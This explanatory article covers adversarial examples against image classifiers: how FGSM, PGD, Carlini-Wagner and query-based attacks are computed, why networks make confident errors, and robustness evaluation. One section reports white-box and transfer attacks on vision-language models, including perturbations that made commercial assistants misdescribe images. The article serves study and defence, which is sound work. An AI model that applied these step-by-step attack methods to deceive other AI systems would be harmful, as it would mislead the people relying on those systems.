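# Adversarial examples in image classifiers, and the contests and DARPA programmes set up to counter them

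## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong output. The change to an image can be too faint for a person to notice, and the model may still misclassify it with high confidence. Researchers have known since 2013 that deep neural networks have this weakness. Efforts to find defences have since included public contests, starting in 2017, and Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency.

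The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a faint, noise-like pattern, computed in one step by the fast gradient sign method. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

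The network classified the added pattern on its own as "nematode", a kind of worm, with only 8.2% confidence, and the pattern is not a faint picture of a gibbon. It changed each value in the image by roughly one step on the 256-step scale that ordinary image files use for brightness. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* adds that the change was made to the 32-bit numbers fed into the network and is too small to alter the 8-bit image. An attacker who could only supply an ordinary image file would need a slightly larger change.

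### Images, scores and gradients

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph has three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255, which programmers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each contains 3,072 numbers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for larger images, contains 150,528.

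A classifier is a function from such a list to one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. A further step, the softmax, turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_k}}$$

The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The ratio between two classes' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits, and it grows exponentially with that gap. With "gibbon" at 99.3%, "panda" can have at most 0.7%, a ratio of about 140 to 1, and a logit lead of 5 is enough to produce that. So a confidence of 99% means that one logit is some way ahead of the rest, which doesn't imply that the network is right 99 times in 100 on images like this one.

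Training a network requires a measure of its error, called the loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The loss is −ln 0.577, or about 0.55, for the original panda image and at least 4.96 for the altered one. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes with each quantity in the calculation. Engineers train a network by computing the gradient with respect to its internal weights and adjusting those weights to reduce the loss. An attacker instead computes the gradient with respect to the pixel values and adjusts the image to increase the loss, leaving the weights unchanged.

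### The definition, and what the budget means

The usual formal definition has two conditions. In the notation of Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, take an image $x$ whose correct class is $c^*$. A perturbation $\delta$ makes an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon.$$

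An altered image is an adversarial example if the classifier's top-scoring class is no longer the true one and the size of the change, measured by some norm, stays within a limit ε. The altered pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1.

This definition uses the budget ε in place of a human observer, assuming that a change smaller than ε leaves the picture's meaning intact. Whether that assumption holds depends on the size of ε. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tried budgets from 2 to 128 steps out of 255 on 50,000 photographs. They judged that people see slight noise at most in budgets up to 16 steps. Near the top of the range, the fast gradient sign method distorted the pictures so much that people could not recognise them either, so a network's error on such an image proves very little.

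The most common limit on changes to a CIFAR-10 image is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, which measures only the largest change to any single value. An attacker may therefore change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps in its range, or about 3%. A red value of 120, for example, could become anything from 112 to 128.

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It allows quite different attacks. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, and turning a single black pixel white, which changes three values by 1 each, gives about 1.73. The two perturbations are almost the same size under L2, but under L-infinity the white pixel is more than thirty times as large. A claim that a network is robust therefore means little unless it specifies the norm and the budget.

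Some work instead looks for the smallest δ that changes the classifier's answer. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) call it a misconception that adversarial examples have to be minimal. The smallest perturbation is a good measure of a network's sensitivity, but an attacker targeting a real system has no reason to stop at the first wrong answer and would use the whole perturbation budget to make the error as secure as possible. Biggio and Roli want evaluators to plot accuracy against a growing budget, because a classifier can be more accurate than another on unaltered images and still have its accuracy collapse at a smaller budget.

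### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, a targeted attack for one that the attacker has picked. The panda attack was untargeted: the perturbation only raised the loss on the true label, and "gibbon" is where the network happened to land. On ImageNet, the large photograph collection from which the panda comes, untargeted attacks often give dull results, since many of its classes are near neighbours. Kurakin and colleagues mention one breed of sled dog passing for another. They therefore also aimed for the class that the network considered least likely, which yields errors like a dog labelled as an airplane. (Biggio and Roli call the two aims "error-generic" and "error-specific", and keep "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples. Readers of the older security literature can easily trip over this.)

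The attacker's knowledge of the model matters just as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute exact gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the labels or confidences that the model returns. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, makes adversarial examples against it, and tries them on the real target. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has separate sections on white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability.

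White-box access is often unrealistic, but researchers assume it to test the worst case. A system that withstands attack only while its weights stay secret fails that test. Even a black-box attacker knows something about the system. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that its makers trained it on pictures of animals, which is enough to start building a substitute model.

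### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Leaving the image unchanged counts as one of these perturbations, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Salvatore and colleagues report a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy, at 8/255, of 0%. For every test image that the network classified correctly, an attack found a perturbation that made it misclassify the image. Networks trained to resist such attacks do much better. The top entry in RobustBench's public ranking has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. An attacker can still make that network misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right, using changes that people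 mostly overlook.

Testing cannot measure robust accuracy exactly, because the set of allowed perturbations is far too large to search. Evaluators instead run strong attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. As *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the ranking, explains, this gives an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors. For example, the second entry in the ranking scores 75.28% under the standard set of attacks but 73.10% under the best attack known. Mathematical certificates, which prove that no allowed perturbation changes the classifier's answer, give a lower bound, though it is often far below the true figure.

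### How researchers found it

The idea of altering an input to evade a classifier is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that spammers could get past a spam filter by changing a few well-chosen words while keeping the message readable. Those filters were linear, meaning each word carried a fixed weight, so it was easy to see which words to change. For some years many people hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and found that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the files.

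That strategy, however, suited linear classifiers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues replaced it with the gradient, which gives the most damaging direction for any classifier whose score varies smoothly. They changed a malicious sample step by step to lower the classifier's "malicious" score, keeping it within a maximum distance of the original.

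For their demonstration on images, they trained a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, to tell 3s from 7s in handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. They allowed a total change in grey level of up to 5,000 across the 784 pixels. The classifier reliably mistook the altered "3" for a "7", although the image only weakly resembled one.

The main experiment was on PDF malware, where the attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine. Small neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, because their score was nearly flat in places and the attack had no useful gradient to follow. When the researchers added a term to the attack that pulled the sample towards typical harmless files, it evaded the neural networks too. They also tested an attacker without access to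 the model, who trained a substitute on just 100 samples labelled by the target. In the basic version of the attack, this attacker did only slightly worse than one with full knowledge of the model.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the same effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, but they had started from a different question. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what deep networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change that would make a network put an image in another class. They expected the background or the object's shape to change visibly, but they could hardly tell the resulting images from the originals.

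They tested several small networks on handwritten digits, then AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, and a network with about a billion adjustable values trained on some ten million YouTube images. For each network, they found an adversarial example for every image they tried. AlexNet labelled every image in one randomly chosen, varied set "ostrich" after an average change of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or less than two steps out of 255. Random noise was much less effective than adversarial changes. Digits buried in noise so heavy that people could barely read them were still classified correctly about half the time, whereas adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

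The other surprise was that an image made to mislead one network often misled others. The paper's evidence for this is more uneven than its later fame suggests. Digits altered to mislead a network with two layers of 200 units produced an error rate of 20.3% in one with two layers of 100, where larger random noise caused no errors. In the opposite direction, the error rate was only 6.6%. Szegedy and colleagues also split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Images made for one network produced 5.9% errors in the other, against 2.4% for noise of similar size. When they enlarged the same perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the errors rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused only 2.7%. Presumably the smallest perturbation that crosses one network's boundary often falls short of another network's slightly different boundary, while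 a larger one in the same direction crosses both.

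## How the misleading perturbation is computed

The simplest white-box attack computes the gradient of the loss once, and stronger attacks recompute it tens or thousands of times. An attacker without the weights has to compute a gradient on another network or estimate one from the target's outputs.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method, which turned the panda into a "gibbon", needs an image $x$, its true class $y$, a budget ε and the network's weights. The attacker runs the image through the network, works out the loss $L$ and computes its gradient with respect to every input value. The perturbation is then

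$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

The attacker raises each pixel value by ε if raising it would increase the loss, or lowers it by ε if lowering it would. The attacker then clips any value outside the valid brightness range. The whole attack takes about as much computation as one training step on one image.

Keeping only the sign of the gradient means that values that barely affect the loss move as far as those that affect it strongly. This is the best choice under an L-infinity limit, which lets each value move by up to ε regardless of the others. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for value $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the change in that value. The sum is largest when every value moves the full distance in the direction that raises the loss. The predicted rise is then $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$,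 and with many thousands of values even tiny gradients add up. Under an L2 limit, moving one value leaves less room to move the others, and the best single step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired class instead of the true one and subtracts the step, which makes that class more likely.

The method's weakness is that the gradient describes the loss only close to the original image. Kurakin and colleagues tested it on Inception v3, a photograph classifier from Google. Even the smallest perturbations they tried halved the classifier's accuracy, but larger ones reduced it almost no further until the change per pixel exceeded 32 of 255 intensity levels, when the noise was plainly visible. The method works less well for targeted attacks. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and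 Wagner tried to push Inception v3 towards randomly chosen classes. They searched for any step size ε that worked and found one for only 2% of images.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The natural repair is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and colleagues did this with steps of 1 out of 255, starting from the original image, and named it the basic iterative method. At a budget of 8 they took ten steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point instead, and this version, projected gradient descent or PGD, became the standard attack. With step size α, it runs as follows:

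1. Add a random amount between −ε and +ε to every value of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current, already altered image.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip every value back to within ε of the original, and to the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If there is time, start again from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

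In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big),$$

where Π stands for the clipping, which mathematicians call a projection. (The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative of the loss.)

When ε = 8/255, the red value of 120 from the earlier example can end anywhere from 112 to 128. The example below uses α = 2/255 and invented gradient signs.

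| Step | Sign of gradient | After the move | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | – | 125 | 125 |
| 1 | + | 127 | 127 |
| 2 | + | 129 | 128 |
| 3 | − | 126 | 126 |
| 4 | − | 124 | 124 |
| 5 | − | 122 | 122 |
| 6 | − | 120 | 120 |
| 7 | − | 118 | 118 |

At step 2, clipping stops the value from leaving its allowed range. At step 3, the gradient's sign changes because all the other values have moved too, and lowering the red value now raises the loss. If the gradient at the original image was also positive, the fast method would have moved this value to 128 and left it there.

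Mądry and colleagues used these settings, seven steps of 2 at a budget of 8, to train a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Testing it with the one-step method alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

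PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss even when a much higher one exists elsewhere in the box. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much better perturbations. Restarts did help a little. On a robust network for handwritten digits, accuracy was 91.8% after 100 steps from one starting point and 89.3% with 20 starting points.

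This evidence covers networks with informative gradients. Where the loss is flat or jagged around the image, the sign in step 3 is nearly random, and PGD can fail on a network that other attacks easily mislead. The small neural networks that at first resisted the 2013 attack on PDF malware detectors had this kind of flat region.

The procedure has hardly changed since. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested classifiers of clothing images with 20 steps, a step size of a quarter of the budget, and three random starts, counting an attack on an image as successful if any start succeeded. This takes 60 gradient computations per image, compared with one for the fast method.

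### The smallest change: Carlini and Wagner's attack

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the most damage. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round, asking for the smallest perturbation that makes the network choose a given target class $t$. Stated directly, this is awkward to solve, because "the network answers $t$" is either true or false and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. They replaced it with a penalty that shrinks gradually as the target class catches up, and minimised

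$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. Suppose the target is "cat", with a logit of 3, and the leading class is "dog", with a logit of 9. The penalty is 6, and it falls as the perturbation raises the "cat" logit or lowers the "dog" logit. The constant κ sets how confident the mistake will be. With κ set to 0, the penalty stops falling at zero, when the two logits are equal. The optimiser can then reduce only the size term, so it shrinks the perturbation until the image is at the boundary between the two classes. With κ set to 5, the penalty keeps falling until the "cat" logit leads by 5, which makes "cat" about 150 times as probable as the next most likely class.

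The penalty uses logits because probabilities work badly. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties on handwritten digits, with random target classes. The logit version succeeded every time, while the same formula with probabilities succeeded 44% of the time. A well-trained network gives the wrong classes probabilities so close to zero that small changes to the image barely affect them. In one measurement, the gradient was about a millionth near the original image and about a half near the closest adversarial example. A constant $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large once the search is under way, and the penalty outweighs the term that keeps the perturbation small. The target's logit, by contrast, rises almost in a straight line along the path from the original to the adversarial image.

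Even with logits, $c$ must be chosen carefully. If it is too small, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found a good value by binary search. In their comparison of penalties they used 20 rounds of search, each with up to 10,000 optimisation steps, though 1,000 steps were usually enough to get close to the best result.

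To keep each altered brightness value between 0 and 1 without clipping, they wrote it as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$ and searched over $w$, which can be any number. They then rounded the result to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. Because the changes were so small, rounding sometimes undid the attack, and they repaired those images by adjusting one value at a time.

The L-infinity version needed a different size term because that norm measures only the largest change. The optimiser would shrink one change while another grew, then do the reverse. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by a tenth each time the attack succeeded. In the random-target test on Inception v3, this attack succeeded on every image, with an average largest change of 0.006, or about one and a half steps on a 255-step pixel scale. The iterative sign method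 succeeded on 99% of images, with an average of 0.01. Both rates are for changes of any size, so they don't show how often the attacks would succeed under a fixed limit.

Carlini and Wagner's attack was often 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, though it never took more than a few minutes per image. It became a standard test of defences mainly because it defeated defensive distillation, which had stopped the earlier attacks. The smallest perturbations often fail on other networks, so Carlini and Wagner recommend setting the confidence parameter κ high when a perturbation has to work on a second network.

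### Attacks without the weights

In a transfer attack, the attacker can run any of these methods on the substitute network and needs only one query to the real target. How well this works depends heavily on the substitute. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and seven-step PGD computed on the network itself reduced this to 50.0%. The same attack reduced accuracy to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy made robust in the same way, and only to 86.0% when computed on a copy trained only on ordinary images.

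They also ran PGD with Carlini and Wagner's logit penalty in place of the usual loss. Against the network itself, this was about as damaging as ordinary PGD, leaving 46.8% accuracy after 30 steps. Against the independent copy it left 78.7%, so a perturbation that works well against one network can evidently be much less effective against another trained the same way.

Attackers try to keep the perturbation from depending on one network's quirks. They average the loss over several substitute networks, randomly alter the image's size or brightness between steps, or add momentum, which smooths the direction from one step to the next. These methods rely on weaknesses that different networks share because they learn similar patterns from similar data.

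Alternatively, the attacker can query the target model itself. If it returns probabilities, the attacker can raise one value in the image slightly, then lower it, and compare the two losses to estimate the gradient for that value. This takes two queries per value, so a full gradient takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 536,406 for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, the size that Inception v3 accepts. PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

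Random sampling reduces the number of queries needed to estimate the gradient. The attacker makes two versions of the image, one with a faint random pattern added and one with it subtracted, and compares their losses. Averaging many such patterns, each weighted by the difference in loss, gives a rough gradient, which is enough for PGD because it uses only the gradient's signs. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues reported in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) that a targeted attack of this kind succeeded against Inception v3 on 99.2% of images at a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The median attack took 11,550 queries, about a fiftieth of the number needed to compute one exact gradient.

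An attacker learns much less from a target that returns only a label, because nearly every small change to the image leaves the label the same. Ilyas and colleagues could still attack such a target, but their success rate fell to 90% and the median number of queries rose to about 2.7 million. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's boundary attack, published in 2017, also needs only the label. The attacker starts with an image that the target already misclassifies, such as random noise. In each round, the attacker takes a small random step sideways and then a small step towards the original photograph, and keeps the new image only if the label is still wrong. After many rounds, the image looks like the original but lies just across the decision boundary.

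Query attacks can be effective, but they are slow and conspicuous. A company can hinder them by charging per query or watching for thousands of near-identical images. Neither measure hinders an attacker who works on a substitute model and submits only one picture.

### Vision-language models

Many current systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer instead of choosing from a list of classes. In a common design, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers that summarise its content, and a language model processes these alongside the question. LLaVA, an open model that researchers often attack, uses the encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text from the web.

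PGD also works on vision-language models if the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, summed over its words. The attacker computes the gradient of this loss back through the language model and the image encoder to the pixels, then changes the pixels to raise the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead writes the desired sentence and changes the pixels to lower that sentence's loss.

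In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision in this way. They took 500 questions from VQA v2, a standard collection of questions about photographs, and ran untargeted white-box PGD with 5 to 30 steps, depending on the budget. An answer counted as correct if it matched or contained any of the human answers, or was contained in one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

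| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.4 | 42.8 |
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 36.2 |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 33.0 |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 36.2 |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 37.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4 | 31.4 |

Fox and colleagues conclude that both models are vulnerable and that Llama, which lost fewer points at the large budgets, may be the more robust. The second conclusion is hard to accept because Llama was already wrong more than half the time on unaltered images, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. Its score on those images was far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, a gap Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to their own setup, such as the prompt format and image preparation.

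The attack also appears to have been weak. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 128/255, so true worst-case accuracy can't rise with the budget, yet Llama's measured accuracy did. At 255/255 an attacker can replace the photograph with any picture, and LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly. A model can guess some of those answers from the question alone, but the figures are best read as a loose upper bound on robustness.

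In June 2026, Malik, Naseer and Khan ran a stronger test in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They attacked the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B at 8/255 with 100 steps of Auto-PGD, a variant that adjusts its own step size. Accuracy on 500 VQA v2 images fell from 75.5% to 26.3%. They then attacked each image using several acceptable answers as the label, because a model steered away from "sofa" may still answer correctly with "couch". After they used more precise arithmetic to attack any images the model still answered correctly, accuracy fell to zero.

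The attacks also lowered LLaVA's score on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, from 121.3 to 6.3 under the single attack and 1.6 under the combined one. When Malik and colleagues chose the false caption in advance and allowed 10,000 steps, they almost always succeeded, though they tested only 25 images with three captions each. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) likewise reports that LLaVA with its original encoder fails almost completely at 8/255.

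The damage seems to happen mostly in the encoder. Malik and colleagues rebuilt LLaVA with an encoder of the same size trained on perturbed images. Its caption score on ordinary photographs barely changed, while its score under the combined attack rose from 1.6 to 53.1.

Open models differ in how often targeted attacks on them succeed. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports targeted success rates above 45% for Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at larger budgets, but only about 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget. Given the results of a better attack on LLaVA, a 2% success rate from one method is weak evidence that Phi is safe.

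Many models rely on similar encoders, so attacks can also work on commercial models whose weights are secret. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, took 1,000 pairs of photographs and altered the first of each pair over 300 steps so that five open networks, three of them versions of CLIP, encoded it much like the second. Their perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 figure. At each step they also varied the brightness and colour balance, so that the perturbation would not depend on one encoder's way of preparing images. In a test on 100 pairs, omitting this variation reduced average success from 85.5% to 67.5%.

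They then asked each commercial model to describe the altered photograph. The description matched the second photograph instead of the first in 69.6% of cases for GPT-5.5, 77.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 82.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Opus 5, which they tested in August 2026, it did so in 75.6% of cases. In the main test, the new method averaged 75.0% across six commercial models, while an older transfer method, M-Attack, averaged 34.8%. Much of the models' apparent robustness was therefore due to the weakness of the older attack. Compressing the images as JPEGs, which removes some fine detail, lowered the new method's success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3% in the 100-pair test.

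Jia and colleagues defined a "match" loosely. The model under attack described both the altered photograph and the intended one, and GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more, which roughly means the same main subject, counted as success. The average score across the six commercial models was 0.60, and since a quarter of the attempts failed, the successful ones averaged at most about 0.8. Yuan, Mao and colleagues used nearly the same test for a similar attack on 15 models in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), so their success rates need the same caution. An attacker without access to the weights can still often make a commercial model report the wrong subject. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), for example, GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6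 all described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog.

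## Why tiny changes add up to a confident error

Gradient attacks succeed because, for almost every image, a small change in some direction greatly disrupts the classifier's output. Researchers first attributed this to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks or to overfitting to the training images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear, and that an image has so many values that tiny changes to all of them add up to a large change in the output.

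### Many small terms in one sum

The effect is easiest to see in a classifier that multiplies every input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a single score. The weights are the gradient of that score, so the best attack under an L-infinity limit again moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of input values. A larger picture adds terms to the sum without reducing ε.

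A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01 and that the attacker changes each value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Each change moves the score by only about 0.00004, but together they move it by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. Suppose also that the score is the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit and starts at −2.94, which gives "cat" a probability of 5%.

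| Change to each value | Score | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.94 | 5% |
| 1/255, random signs | −2.94 ± 0.015 | 4.9% to 5.1% |
| 1/255, signs matched to the weights | 2.96 | 95% |
| 2/255, signs matched to the weights | 8.86 | 99.99% |

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their sum grows with the square root of the number of values, which is about 388 here, so they typically move the score by 388 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or 0.015. The matched changes move the score 388 times as far, although both perturbations are the same size under any norm. This is why networks tolerate heavy random noise but fail under much fainter adversarial changes. It also explains why training on noisy images helps so little. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise added, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4%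 for a network trained without noise.

In a truly linear classifier, small changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and a perturbation of 0.25 per pixel raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large change per pixel, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them easily.

Deep networks consist largely of linear parts, though they are not linear overall. Most use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which makes networks easier to train. It leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two behaviours, the whole network is exactly linear (plus a constant). When Goodfellow and colleagues steadily altered an image of a digit along the fast-gradient direction, the logits changed in nearly straight segments,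 and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of step sizes. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions of image space.

Broad regions help explain why perturbations transfer. A perturbation made for one network will harm another if it points even roughly along the second network's gradient, and networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on digits that a deep network had misclassified. When a simple linear classifier also got them wrong, it chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was only 54.3% for a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose scores fade with distance from a set of learned centres.

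### Why the wrong answer is so confident

Nothing stops the score at the boundary between two classes. In the worked example, a change of 1/255 moves it well past the boundary, and a second step of the same size adds another 5.9. Because the softmax is exponential, it soon saturates, so with two classes, increasing the lead beyond about 5 barely changes the probabilities. The probabilities must also add up to 1 across the classes the network was trained on, so any probability the true class loses goes to the other classes, and none is reserved for inputs unlike anything seen before.

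Goodfellow and colleagues found that most of the networks they attacked assigned high confidence to their wrong answers. The average was 97.6% for their deep network for digits and 96.6% for a network for CIFAR-10 photographs. The simple linear classifier misclassified more of the adversarial digits (99.9%), but its average confidence was only 79.3%.

ReLU networks can be just as confident about inputs that resemble nothing in their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this for almost any starting input in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018). A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions and is linear within each. When an input is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, every logit changes linearly with α, so the gap between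 the largest logit and the others grows without limit, and the probability of the leading class tends to 1. The proof assumes only that no two classes have identical weights in that region.

Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to valid images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested a CIFAR-10 network on random noise. The median noise input reached 99.9% confidence when they multiplied it by 8.1. After they clipped the enlarged inputs back to the valid brightness range, the network still gave 99.9% of them a confidence above 95%. On noise that they had blurred and rescaled, its average confidence was 82.5%, not far below its 94.9% on real test photographs.

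High confidence far from the data seems related to confident errors on adversarial examples, but it cannot be the whole reason for them, because adversarial examples lie close to real images. Hein and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 network to spread its probability evenly over all classes when given noise, including the most misleading variations of that noise. Although its training included no adversarial photographs, its average confidence on them was 63.3%, against 100.0% for the ordinary network, and it was no less accurate on unaltered photographs. Even so, ranking images by its confidence separated adversarial photographs from ordinary ones hardly better than chance.

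RBF networks are less confident when adversarial examples fool them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one that misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% confidence on unaltered digits. Such networks are confident only about inputs close to what they have learned, so they are also poor at recognising a familiar object in a new form. Attempts to train deeper versions went badly.

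### Where the linear account falls short

Attacks that take several gradient steps do much better than the one-step fast gradient sign method, as the attacks on Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network and on Inception v3 showed. If a network were linear across the whole perturbation budget, the single step would already find the best perturbation. Salvatore and colleagues make the same objection to the linear explanation and conclude that the network's nonlinearity also matters.

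The worked example also omits that the score for the original photograph is itself a sum of 150,528 terms, so a larger picture can strengthen the evidence for the right answer as well as the effect of the perturbation. Which effect is larger depends on how the weights align with natural images. Tanay and Griffin argued in 2016 that the boundary between classes often tilts, so that it passes close to the images along directions in which natural images hardly vary. Training does little to correct this tilt, because few training images differ in those directions.

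A network of linear parts does not have to be fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves point out that a network with a hidden layer can, in principle, keep its answer constant under small changes to every training image, which a purely linear classifier cannot do. Networks built from ordinary ReLU units become much more robust when engineers train them on perturbed images. Linearity makes bad weights easy to exploit, but it does not explain why training produces them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace these weights to patterns in the data that predict the class well but that people cannot make out.

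### In high dimensions, almost everything is near an edge

Other explanations start from the geometry of spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions and require no assumption about how the classifier works. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built an artificial problem simple enough to analyse exactly. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on.

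A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. But an attack still found errors by moving points only along their own sphere, which never changed the correct answer. The nearest error to a typical point on the inner sphere was about 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

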